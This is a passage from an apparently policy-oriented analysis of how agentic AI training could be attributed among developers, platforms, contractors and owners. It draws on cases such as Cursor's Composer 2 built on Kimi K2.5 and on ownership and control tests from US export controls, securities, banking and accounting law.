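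Amazon's Nova Forge splits the training loop between Amazon and the client. AWS said at the launch that clients can start from early versions of Amazon's Nova models and mix their own data with Amazon's. AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* describes how the loop works for tasks with many steps. Amazon's system requests a batch of attempts. Software running on the client's side manages the exchange with the model, calls the reward function and sends back the finished attempts. Amazon's trainer then updates the weights. Both companies handle the attempts, so an inspector could compare their records. However, for Nova training on its HyperPod clusters, AWS keeps the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, in storage that it manages. Amazon also gives the detailed documentation only to subscribers and treats it as confidential, so an inspector would need help from Amazon or the client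 to find out exactly what the trainer does.

Amazon will take on still more of the work if the client prefers. AWS's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026) mentions a version, now generally available, for teams that don't want to manage the environment side. In a related service that began in June, Amazon manages the training loop, runs the attempts, collects the trajectories and manages the checkpoints, according to AWS News' *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026). The client provides an environment and pays by the token.

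On all of these platforms, the client decides what to reward and another company's machines change the weights. Scher and colleagues define training as optimising parameters, which, read literally, makes Amazon the trainer. But Amazon doesn't have to understand a reward function that runs on the client's servers. The client seems the better declaring entity because it knows what it wanted the model to learn. The platform can confirm that a run took place, when it happened and which model it started from.

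Platforms could probably do more than confirm dates. OpenAI screened its clients' training data automatically and tested each finished model for 13 kinds of harmful content, such as hate and advice on crime. It blocked models that failed too often. None of the 13 categories concerned autonomy, but a company that can run these checks on every job could also ask each client whether the tasks involved tools and many steps, and record the answer.

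### Contractors that return a trained model

If Alder sends its weights to Birch and gets back an agent, Birch keeps most of the evidence of how the agent was trained. Alder's contract may specify a target, such as a success rate on certain tasks, and let Birch choose the training rewards. By comparing the weights Alder sent with the weights it got back, an inspector could establish that someone had trained the model, but would learn little about how. Alder could not fill in its own declaration unless the contract gave it the training logs.

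The public record contains less about this kind of work than about platforms, though one prominent announcement comes close to describing it. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote on 10 November that enterprises can start from a capable open model and post-train it with "a fraction of the resources required at the frontier". Foody says Mercor supplies the data and evaluation, while model builders and computing companies provide the foundation. Foody also mentions "post-training infrastructure" that serves both AI laboratories and enterprises, which could mean that Mercor runs some training itself, but Foody does not say so.

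The difference matters to a bank that hires Mercor. If the bank's engineers run the training loop, the bank has done the training itself with purchased materials. If Mercor runs it and delivers the weights, the bank is in Alder's position and may believe that it has trained nothing. Either way, the bank has to account for a starting model made by a company that may not know about the bank.

### Composer 2

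In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding agent called Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. VentureBeat reported that within hours an outside developer passed Cursor's traffic through a proxy and found the identifier of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The companies have since confirmed that Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi. Their statements only partly support the rest of the usual account, which is that Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms, hosted the training.

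*A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model for Cursor's Composer 2 and thanks Fireworks. In a congratulatory post on 20 March, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks' "hosted RL [reinforcement learning] and inference platform" under an authorised commercial partnership. That phrase suggests that Fireworks ran the training.

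The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower role for Fireworks. Cursor first trained Kimi further on a large body of code, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Cursor set the rewards for correctness, concision and behaviour, and penalised the model for habits such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. The model attempted the tasks in virtual machines on Cursor's internal platform, with copies of the tools in Cursor's product. Cursor's own training software then computed the weight changes.

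Fireworks ran the model during those attempts, and its machines generated each action. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the changes in the weights to shared storage and Fireworks downloaded them, so that the next attempts came from the updated model. Kimi has about a trillion parameters, but the changes compressed to a few gigabytes. Each piece of text passes through only some of Kimi's parts, and the two systems had to match closely, so Fireworks reported which parts it had used and Cursor's trainer used the same ones. Fireworks describes its contribution similarly, as the "inference and rollout layer" that saved Cursor from building its own.

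Fireworks held a working copy of the model throughout and produced every action that Cursor rewarded or penalised, but it did not choose rewards or calculate updates. Under Scher and colleagues' definition it trained nothing, although it did a substantial part of the work. In a sample log that OpenAI publishes for its own service, one step took 732 seconds, including 227 spent generating answers and 402 updating the weights. Generation may well take a larger share in coding sessions with hundreds of tool calls. A declaration naming only the company that updated the weights would leave out Fireworks and a second set of records, which an inspector could use to compare the model versions Fireworks downloaded with the number of training steps Cursor reported.

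#### What came with Kimi

Moonshot's contribution is harder to classify because Kimi K2.5 could already act as a coding agent when Cursor began training it. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives Kimi 47.3 and Composer 2 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in several programming languages, Cursor measured 65.1 for Kimi and 73.7 for Composer 2. But Moonshot's published score for Kimi was 73.0, which would leave almost no improvement. On Cursor's internal benchmark, which resembles its customers' work, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3. Cursor's training clearly added a lot, at least for that kind of work, but some of Composer 2's ability to act as an agent was already in Kimi's weights.

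After the discovery, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, Moonshot's Kimi (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). Cursor therefore used about three times as much computing power as went into Kimi. That ratio measures effort and doesn't show how much of the agent's behaviour came from each company. Cursor could describe its own share of the training in detail, but for the rest it would have to rely on what Moonshot had published or was willing to tell it.

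Moonshot did that training for a general model that anyone could download, not for Cursor, so counting the work as Cursor's own would stretch the idea of attribution a long way. It would be enough for Cursor to name the starting model and say whether, as far as it knew, the model had already had agentic training. Cursor did not name the model at the March launch.

#### The arrival of SpaceX

The ownership of the chain then changed. In April 2026 Cursor announced that it would train on Colossus, the computing site of xAI, the Grok developer that SpaceX had absorbed in February. By June the arrangement had become closer than the rental it first appeared to be, and Fortune (2026) quoted SpaceX as saying that its AI unit had been "jointly training a model with Cursor" for the past few months. In July the two companies introduced Grok 4.5 together. Peers's *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little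 Help From Cursor* described Cursor at that point as a "soon-to-be subsidiary". *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) reports that the purchase took effect on 14 August.

Composer 2 was finished before any of this. If SpaceX had to declare its subsidiaries' training today, whether that included Composer 2 would depend on whether the rule was based on who owned Cursor during the training or who owns it when SpaceX signs the declaration. The joint work is harder to deal with because two separate companies trained a model together for several months, and each could have left it to the other to declare. A rule could prevent that by requiring both to declare the whole run, though this would create some duplication.

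### Trajectories from someone else's model

Composer 2 inherited Kimi's training through its weights. Training on a model's outputs, or distillation, can pass on trained behaviour without them. Suppose that Birch has trained its own agent by reinforcement learning and sells Alder 50,000 recordings of it at work. Alder trains its model to make the recorded actions more probable. For a task x with actions a and observations o, it reduces the quantity

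L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that Alder's model gives to the recorded action after everything that came before it. Birch's reward appears nowhere in the formula. It taught Birch's model how to act, and Birch may have used it again to discard failed attempts before the sale, but Alder never needs to see it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, contains the best-known measurement of how much ability can be transferred by training on another model's outputs. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It also trained the same base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, without reinforcement learning. The model trained on R1's examples did better on every test in the comparison. It scored 72.6% against 47.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition,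 62.1% against 55.0% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 57.2% against 40.2% on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. The gap was smallest on MATH-500, at 94.3% against 91.6%, where both scores were close to the maximum.

The models in these tests only had to give answers, not do long work with tools, so the results don't settle the matter for agents. DeepSeek also gave the smaller model far less reinforcement learning than a determined developer might. Still, the cheap coding agent that Shen and colleagues trained on recordings alone is evidence that the same holds for agents. A developer behind the frontier has good technical and financial reasons to let another company's model do the trial and error.

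That makes the supply of trajectories the hardest arrangement to attribute. With a platform or a contractor, someone applies a reward to Alder's model, and a rule can depend on who did so and for whom. When Birch supplies trajectories, nobody applies a reward to Alder's model. Birch rewarded its own model, perhaps a year earlier and for its own purposes, and might have done the same without Alder. Alder can truthfully report that it used no environment, grader or reward.

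If the teacher is an open model, there may be no sale at all, because Alder can download it, run it on its own machines and make the recordings itself. The company that trained the teacher would then have no contract, invoice or log of the use to show an inspector. Something like this happened with Kimi K2.5, the same model Cursor used. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of training used data generated by open models, including Kimi. If that data included agent trajectories, which it may not have, Kimi's training contributed to two American agents within about four months, to one through the weights and to the other through text. Cursor's customers could find the connection through the weights in their network traffic, but text leaves no such identifier. Clients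 can now fine-tune Inkling on Tinker, which adds another company to the chain whose records need not name Moonshot.

Attributing all of a teacher's training to everyone who learns from it would solve this but cover far too much. Ten recordings would hardly change a large model, while 800,000 examples evidently did, and there is no obvious point between them at which Birch's training becomes Alder's. Asking only whether a developer used distillation wouldn't work well either, because the teacher is sometimes the developer's own model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a form of distillation in which the model, the successor to Composer 2, acts as its own teacher, so no outside company takes part. When the model calls a tool that does not exist, for example, Cursor inserts a hint listing the available tools and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains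 the model toward those changed probabilities without the hint.

Attributing Birch's training to Birch and the imitation to Alder is easier. Alder ran the imitation step on its own weights and has the files. If the definition of agentic training includes imitation, Alder must declare the run and name the model that made the recordings, and no one has to decide whether Birch was working for Alder. This depends on Alder recognising the recordings as agent trajectories. It would recognise a folder of tool calls and results, but probably not trajectories rewritten as prose.

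## How far does an ownership test reach? The US affiliates rule of 2025

The simplest attribution rule would depend only on who owned the company that did the training, not on who chose the rewards or kept the logs. If Alder held enough shares in Birch, Birch's training would count as Alder's. In 2025 the United States adopted an ownership test like this for export controls. Its drafters had to decide how large a stake matters, whether to add up the stakes of different owners, how far down a chain of companies to go, and what to do when nobody knows who owns what. Anyone writing an ownership test for AI training would have to answer the same questions.

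### The Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of American goods, software and technology. It first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about foreign organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The government has since widened the grounds for listing to include other activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, counts more than 3,000 parties on the list. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed organisation any item covered by that organisation's entry, and BIS generally starts from a presumption of refusal. A committee of officials from several departments decides whom to list, and must have "specific and articulable facts" about each organisation.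 It adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

Until September 2025, BIS applied the list under a "legally distinct" standard. A branch or division is part of the listed company, so the restrictions applied to it even if it traded under another name. An incorporated subsidiary is a separate legal person, as in the Salomon case, so the restrictions did not apply to it unless BIS listed it too. However, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), which the bureau has since updated, a subsidiary or even an unrelated company is probably breaking the law if it acts as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" to get a listed company something it could not buy itself.

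A listed company could therefore register a new company abroad and order through it. To list the new company, BIS would have to discover it, gather evidence and publish another rule, and by then the listed company might have registered another. BIS gave this as its main reason for changing the standard. Its press release announcing the change, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), called the old position a "significant loophole".

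### What the rule says

BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the affiliates rule, took effect on 29 September 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register the next day. It extended a listed company's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies own a stake of 50% or more, "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate". It did the same for companies on a separate list of military end users and for some people and companies under sanctions.

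Ownership of exactly 50% is enough, so the rule covers an equal joint venture between a listed company and a partner that has done nothing wrong. BIS at first softened this with a temporary licence for joint ventures whose other partner had its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries. The rule also closed a smaller gap by automatically extending a Chinese company's listing to, for example, its own sales office in Malaysia. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, could find this change only in an explanatory table and invited readers to point out where it appeared in the regulations.

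BIS took the 50% test from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which blocks, or freezes, the property of people and companies under sanctions. The law firm White & Case traces the Treasury's test to February 2008, when OFAC announced that it would treat a company as blocked if a blocked person owned at least half of it. Until August 2014, OFAC informally advised that the stakes of several blocked owners should not be added together. *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) reversed this, and since then a company has also been treated as blocked if two blocked owners hold 25% each.

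#### Companies A to D

BIS illustrates the rule with four companies, A, B, C and D. A and B are on the Entity List. A owns 35% of C and B owns 15%. Neither owns half of C alone, but the restrictions apply to C because their stakes add up to 50%. C owns 50% of D. Because C is itself restricted, its whole stake in D counts, and the restrictions apply to D too. Yet A and B together have an economic interest of only 25% in D (50% of 50%), of which 17.5% is A's and 7.5% is B's.

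The test works one level at a time. A company's stakes in other companies count in full if listed owners hold at least 50% of it between them, and otherwise do not count at all. *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, explains that the Treasury disregards a stake held through a company below the threshold instead of counting it in proportion. BIS designed its rule to be consistent with the Treasury's, so it presumably does the same. The table adds three companies, E, X and Y, to the example and assumes that no other listed company holds shares in them.

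| Company | Relevant shareholders | Combined economic interest of A and B | Do the restrictions apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A 35%, B 15% | 50% | Yes |
| D | C 50% | 25% | Yes |
| E | D 50% | 12.5% | Yes |
| X | A 49% | 49% | No |
| Y | X 100% | 49% | No |

A's interest in Y is almost twice A and B's combined interest in D, but only D is restricted. This result looks arbitrary if the rule is meant to measure who profits, but makes more sense if the rule is a rough measure of influence. A company with half the shares in the one below it usually has a large say in what that company does, so influence doesn't halve at each step as dividends do.

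#### The strictest owner, and owners nobody can identify

When listed owners are subject to different licence terms, the strictest terms apply. In BIS's example, A needs a licence for every item that American export rules cover, with a presumption of refusal. B needs one only for items on a narrower control list, and BIS decides its applications case by case. A's terms apply to C, and would still apply if A held 15% of C and B held 35%.

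Red Flag 29, a warning sign that BIS added to its guidance, applies when an exporter knows that a customer has a listed shareholder but not how large the stake is. The exporter must find out the percentage or apply for a licence, unless an exception is available. The application must name the listed owners, describe the exporter's inquiries and explain why they failed. If BIS finds that the stake is below 50%, it returns the application as unnecessary. Not knowing therefore puts the exporter at a disadvantage, whereas it would help Alder under a declaration limited to what Alder knew.

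Smaller stakes don't bring a company under the restrictions. A "significant" minority holding by a listed company, or directors who sit on both boards, is a red flag that obliges the exporter to investigate further. BIS said in its published answers to questions that the rule concerns ownership, not control. A company would therefore stay outside the rule even if a listed company held 49% of its shares and could choose every director, although the exporter would have to check carefully where the goods were going. BIS can also list a minority-owned company by name if it has the evidence.

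Liability is strict, so an exporter that ships to a covered company without a licence breaks the rule even if it did not know about the listed owner, though BIS considers knowledge when it sets the penalty. A covered company can ask the committee to amend its owner's entry to exclude it. The committee can agree if it sees no significant risk that the company will pass goods on to its owner. BIS expected about 35 such requests a year.

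### Six weeks in force

Almost nothing is known about how well the rule works, because it applied for only six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 and provided for its automatic return a year later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on 5 November 2026, extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS appears to have announced nothing newer by early December. For now the legally distinct standard applies again, so a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiary is outside the restrictions unless BIS names it.

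Trade diplomacy seems to explain the delay better than second thoughts about the drafting. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. Four days after BIS filed the extension, Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026) reported that China would keep its own controls suspended for two more months to implement what the two sides had agreed in their latest trade talks.

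#### What industry objected to

American business groups mostly accepted the rule's aim but complained about the work of complying. The US-China Business Council (2025), whose members are around 270 companies doing business in China, acknowledged that BIS was trying to deter circumvention. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that the rule added thousands, and possibly tens of thousands, of companies to the 3,000 names on the list. Exporters could not look up any of the added companies. BIS concedes that the government's combined screening list is no longer complete. Exporters can pay private firms for ownership data, but these firms use different sources and can disagree about the same company. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) says that no tool has complete data, and doubts that full compliance is feasible if BIS punishes exporters for owners that a good tool failed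 to find.

The National Foreign Trade Council (2025), another business association, argued that strict liability and Red Flag 29 together would oblige a cautious exporter to recheck a customer's owners before every shipment, in case someone had sold shares since the last one. It asked BIS to publish a watchlist of the affiliates BIS already knew about. It also opposed lowering the threshold below 50%, an option on which BIS had invited comments.

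The council's best argument concerns the strictest-owner clause. In December 2024 BIS put especially tight restrictions on some companies because they might help to make advanced chips. Under the affiliates rule, a subsidiary that makes something else would face the same presumption of refusal. The council wanted BIS to exempt affiliates that are not engaged in the conduct that got the owner listed, if nothing else suggests they would divert goods. But the old problem involved new companies with no record of any conduct, and an easily claimed exemption would let such companies avoid the restrictions again.

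These groups represent companies that lose sales under the rule, so their forecasts of harm deserve some scepticism. BIS's forecast is also hard to accept. It expected about 245 extra licence applications a year, which is one for every 41 newly covered companies if the rule covers 10,000 more. The forecast could still prove right if sellers drop these customers instead of applying, but the industry fears that outcome.

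BIS answered some of this in advance, arguing in the preamble that exporters should already be checking for 50% ownership because of the Treasury's rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association replied that the Treasury's rule generally binds Americans, while BIS's covers the goods themselves, even when one foreign company resells an American part to another. In its published answers, BIS told exporters to screen separately for affiliates and said private services might help. BIS has not responded to the comments. It said in both suspension notices that it had not considered them and would do so in later rulemaking.

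### Down from a parent, up from a subsidiary

The affiliates rule extends a restriction from a listed parent to the companies it owns. A training declaration would have to work in the opposite direction, attributing a subsidiary's training of a model to the developer that signs, and this changes what the owners have to do.

The restriction works without any action by A and B. Once the rule covers D, exporters stop shipping to D without a licence, even if A and B don't cooperate or know about it. Suppose instead that A and B are AI developers, that D has trained an agent, and that the same chain of shareholdings is used to decide who must declare the training. Both A and B would have to declare it. But B holds only 15% of C, which holds half of D. B probably can't make C's managers obtain D's logs, and it may never have heard of the training run. Under strict liability, B would be answerable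 for facts it had no power to discover. A developer that owns 90% of a subsidiary would have little reason to object to the same duty, since it can normally insist on seeing the records. An equal joint venture falls between these cases, because the other partner may refuse to provide them.

A declaration would be easier in another respect, because Alder knows which shares it holds, while exporters have to investigate strangers, often in countries where records are poor or the inquiry itself is legally risky. A regulator could require each developer to file a list of its subsidiaries and update it after every purchase or sale, which would avoid most of the arguments about screening tools. The timing of the ownership check would need more thought, because a shipment happens on one day and a training run can last for months. A rule could count a subsidiary's training if the developer held the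 required stake at any time during the run.

The affiliates rule also doesn't extend upward to parents or sideways to sister companies. If a subsidiary is on the Entity List, its parent is not covered by default, and exporters receive only a warning to be careful with the parent. Suppose a holding company, Cedar, owns all of Alder and Birch, and Birch trains Alder's model. Alder has no shares in Birch, so a test that worked down from Alder would not count Birch's training as Alder's. To include it, the test would have to go up to Cedar, the ultimate parent, and then down through everything Cedar owns. A regulator that copied BIS's wording would also have to delete the word "foreign", because the affiliates rule does not apply to a listed company's American subsidiaries.

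An ownership test that starts with the parent company would count all of Cursor's new training as SpaceX's since August 2026, when SpaceX bought Cursor. That is reasonable if the declaration covers everything a corporate group trains. If the declaration covers only one version of Grok, most of Cursor's work may be unrelated to it. The trade council made a similar complaint about subsidiaries that make something other than advanced chips. Shareholdings can show whose records SpaceX should search, but someone still has to establish which training went into which model.

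#### Several laboratories as part-owners

Suppose three developers each hold 20% of Birch, and its founders hold the rest. If the ownership test applies to each owner separately, none of the three has to declare anything Birch does. If it applies to their combined stake of 60%, as BIS's test does, all three are responsible.

Export control can merge three sets of restrictions by applying the strictest, but three duties to declare don't merge that way. Reporting a fifth of a training run would be meaningless, so each developer would have to declare the whole run. If Birch had trained the model for only one of them, the other two would be reporting a competitor's work, and Birch would have to show them details that the competitor had paid to keep secret. It would be sensible to require a declaration only from the developer that received the model, but that would attribute the training by whom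 the work was for, and the shareholdings would no longer matter.

Adding stakes together also makes one owner's duties depend on another's investments. A's 35% of C counts only because B owns 15%. If B sold its shares to a pension fund, A would no longer have to declare C's training, even though A's own relationship with C had not changed. A would therefore have to track B's holdings as well as its own.

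#### An independent contractor

An ownership test misses the original arrangement between Alder and Birch and most of the outside work described so far. A contract rather than a shareholding linked Cursor to Fireworks, and contracts also link most developers to their data vendors. Mercor bought Deeptune, so the test would attribute Deeptune's environments to Mercor, but not to the developers that trained on them.

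BIS's warning about agents, fronts and shell companies applies to companies with no common ownership, but it is aimed at those that help a listed company evade the rules. A clause limited to deliberate avoidance would leave out ordinary outsourcing. BIS used a broader phrase in a separate November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, which restricted data centres that provide significant computing "to or for" certain companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

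#### Forty-nine per cent

If Alder buys 49% of Birch and the founders keep 51%, a 50% ownership test gives the same result as if Alder had bought nothing. The result would change if the founders sold at least 1% of Birch to another developer and the rule added the two developers' stakes together. Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI is also just below the threshold.

A lower threshold would bring in more companies, but developers could still keep their stakes just below it, at 24% if the line were 25%. It would also worsen the problem of access to records, since a developer with a quarter of the shares has less power to demand training logs than one with half. BIS's treatment of minority stakes may be a better model than its threshold. The regulator could require Alder to report a 49% stake in Birch and describe any training Birch had done for it, without making Alder answer for everything else Birch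 did. The regulator would have to define which stakes count. BIS left "significant minority ownership" undefined, and the Semiconductor Industry Association asked it to specify such things as board seats, proxy votes and special shares.

The association also pointed out that a company restricted under the affiliates rule can escape the restrictions by changing its ownership, while a company BIS has listed by name stays restricted until BIS removes it. An owner with exactly half of a company needs to sell only a 1% stake in the company. After the sale, the owner may still appoint the same directors, hold the same vetoes and be the company's largest customer.

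## When does one company control another without owning half of it?

An owner that cuts its stake in a company from 50% to 49% usually keeps its power, because other shareholders often don't vote. If 70% of votes are cast, a shareholder with just over 35% can outvote all the others. At 50% turnout, just over 25% is enough. Laster (2026), in *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, describes a 2003 Delaware case in which the judge relied partly on this reasoning. The chairman and chief executive of the company, Cysive, held 35% of its shares. The judge found that this stake made him the dominant force in any contested election, and that his hands-on management added to his power.

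A control test treats one company's acts as another's when the second has power over the first, whatever the shareholding. Lawmakers have written such tests for share offerings, banks, cartels and foreign investment. None of them covers AI training, so they can be applied to it only by analogy.

### Power without a threshold

After the crash of 1929, Congress wanted the law to cover people who ran companies from behind the scenes. The Securities Act of 1933 made anyone who controlled a company liable for its violations, but Congress deliberately left "control" undefined. A House committee explained that control did not depend on "a mathematical formula of 51 percent of voting power".

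The Securities and Exchange Commission later supplied the missing definition, and its wording has hardly changed since 1948. *Definitions of terms* (2011) defines control as "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company, whether through voting shares, a contract or anything else. A company's affiliates are those that control it, those it controls and those under the same controller. If the holding company Cedar owns both Alder and Birch, Birch is Alder's affiliate, although a test that covered only the companies Alder owns would miss it.

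The drawback is that companies often can't be sure of the answer in advance. Laster quotes a securities lawyer who wrote in 1966 that shareholdings, offices and titles rarely settle a close case by themselves. Under a 1947 rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Disclaimer of control*, a company registering shares may deny control if there is reasonable doubt about it, but must then state the facts that bear on the question. A similar clause in a training declaration would let Alder deny that it controls Birch, provided it listed its shares, board seats and contracts. The regulator could then reach its own view.

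The US government's rules for reviewing foreign investment list more sources of power. eCFR's *Control* includes board seats, proxy votes, special shares, contracts, informal arrangements to act together and a "dominant minority" of the votes. The power counts "whether or not exercised", so an investor can have control without ever using it.

### Percentages as a starting point

Other laws use a percentage to set the burden of proof. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, which regulates investment funds, the law presumes that an owner of more than 25% of a company's votes controls it and that an owner of 25% or less does not. Evidence can overturn either presumption. In one case that Laster describes, a shareholder held only 17% but had once held 67%. The shareholder's officers still had 4 of the 11 board seats and two senior executive posts, and the other seven directors had all joined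 when its stake was larger. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that the shareholder still had control. A developer that spun off its training team and kept a sixth of the shares might be in a similar position.

Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares or can choose most of its directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that a company with a smaller stake has "a controlling influence", although the Act presumes there is none when the company holds around 5% of the votes or less.

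The Federal Reserve's regulations presume that a company with 5% of another's votes controls it if business between the two makes up at least 10% of the second company's revenue or expenses. That threshold falls to 5% for a company with 10% of the votes, and to 2% for one with 15%. The regulations also presume control when a company holds a third or more of another's total equity, including nonvoting shares.

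### Unused power and proven influence

Under the international accounting standard IFRS 10, a company must combine another company's accounts with its own if it meets three conditions. It must have power over the activities that most affect the other company's returns, its own returns must vary with the other company's performance, and it must be able to use its power to change its own returns. The third condition excludes, for example, someone who manages other people's money for an ordinary fee.

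In the standard's examples, control depends on how the other shareholders' votes are divided. An investor with 48% of the votes has control if thousands of others hold the rest and none has more than 1%. An investor with 45% doesn't have control if two others hold 26% each, because those two can together block the investor's decisions.

American accounting rules differ in detail but also treat power over a company separately from financial exposure to it. Meta holds 20% of a venture that is building a data centre campus in Louisiana. At the end of March 2026, Meta's maximum exposure to loss from the venture was about $46 billion. Even so, Meta leaves the venture out of its consolidated accounts because it lacks the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's performance.

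Under IFRS 10, an investor can control a company through power it has never used. EU competition law requires more. A parent is liable for a subsidiary's cartel only if it actually exercised "decisive influence" over the subsidiary, so that the two formed a single economic unit. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), a case about a cartel in a vitamin for animal feed, the Court of Justice confirmed that the European Commission may presume this influence when the parent owns all the shares. The parent can rebut the presumption by proving that the subsidiary acted independently, but Akzo failed to do so. If the parent owns a smaller stake, the Commission normally has to prove the influence. In 2021 the court extended the presumption to Goldman Sachs, which had held all the votes in a cable maker but not all the shares.

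For a training declaration, a company's power over another affects which records it can be expected to produce, even if it has never used that power. If Alder could order Birch to hand over its training logs, a regulator can reasonably expect Alder to produce them. But only evidence of what Alder did can show whether it took part in the training.

### The outbound investment rules

The Treasury's outbound investment programme defines control mostly by percentage of votes. Since January 2025 it has required Americans to report some investments in Chinese chip and AI companies and has banned others. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes that Americans also have duties concerning their "controlled foreign entities". The current regulations define such an entity as a foreign company with an American parent, which must take all reasonable steps to stop it from making a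 banned investment. A parent is usually a company or person with more than 50% of the votes, either among the shareholders or on the board, though the general partner of a partnership and the adviser of an investment fund also count. An American company with 49% of the votes and extensive contractual rights would therefore not normally be a parent.

In December 2025 Congress gave the programme a statutory basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. According to the law firm Pillsbury, investors must report covered transactions that they or their controlled foreign entities knowingly make. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October, would implement the Act and keep certain current definitions where the Act allows. The department is accepting comments until 7 December, and the final rules are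 due around March 2027.

The Act more clearly changed the definition of the foreign companies that Americans may not freely invest in. The law firm O'Melveny explains that the current definition covers companies in China, companies at least 50% owned by them, and some companies that depend on them financially. JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions* reports that the Act adds companies "subject to the direction or control" of certain Chinese entities. Less than three months earlier, BIS had adopted its affiliates rule, which depends on ownership alone, although BIS was also worried about Chinese companies avoiding restrictions.

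### Controlling a company and running a plant

All these tests concern the relationship between two companies. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court explained why that can be the wrong relationship to examine. CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, bought a business with a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, in 1965 through a wholly owned subsidiary, Ott, and sold it in 1972. State officials later found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste at the site. In 1989 the federal government sued CPC and others for the cleanup costs, which ran well into the tens of millions of dollars.

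Under the pollution statute, anyone who had "operated" the plant had to pay. The trial court held CPC liable because it owned all of Ott, had chosen Ott's board and had placed its own officials in Ott's management. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning (the opinion is on FindLaw). A parent company is not liable for its subsidiary's acts merely because it owns or controls the subsidiary. It can be liable for them if it has misused the company form, for instance to commit fraud. Otherwise it is liable only for its own acts, so the trial court should have examined CPC's dealings with the plant instead of its dealings with Ott. The plant's operator was anyone who managed or directed the work that caused the pollution, which could include a saboteur who broke in at night.

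The Court then distinguished running a plant from ordinary supervision. A parent may monitor results, approve budgets and set general policies without becoming the operator. Someone who holds posts at both companies is presumed to act for the subsidiary when doing its work. That presumption weakens as the person's conduct departs from normal corporate practice, and is weakest when an act plainly harms the subsidiary but helps the parent. One CPC manager, G.R.D. Williams, had no post at Ott but had issued directives on how Ott should respond to environmental regulators. Because of this evidence, the Court sent the case back for more findings without deciding whether CPC had operated the plant.

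If a training run takes the place of the plant, the operator is whoever directs the training. Suppose Alder owns all of Birch but only approves its annual budget. Alder controls Birch, but Birch runs the training. If Alder instead owns no shares in Birch, but Alder's engineers choose the rewards, read the trajectories every day and decide when to stop, then Alder is running the training on Birch's premises. Because a share register doesn't show who runs the training, an inspector would need evidence such as messages, access logs and approvals.

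*Bestfoods* was about who should pay for a clean-up, and its approach is too narrow to be the only rule for declarations. In the original example, Alder asks for the result and pays for it, but does not control Birch or direct the training.

### Meta's 49% of Scale AI

On 12 June 2025 the data vendor Scale AI announced an investment by Meta. Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), put it at $14.35 billion. Meta's stake is 49%, which implies that the whole company is worth about $29.3 billion. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that the stake has no voting rights. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta's "superintelligence" team (O'Brien, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, 2025) but kept a seat on Scale's board. The two companies also agreed to do substantially more business together, and *Meta Befriends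 Scale AI* reports that Meta received priority access to Scale's data operations.

The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025) relays a CNBC report that Meta bought 49% of Scale to avoid the regulatory risks of buying the whole company. Those risks presumably came from merger control, since there was no training declaration to avoid.

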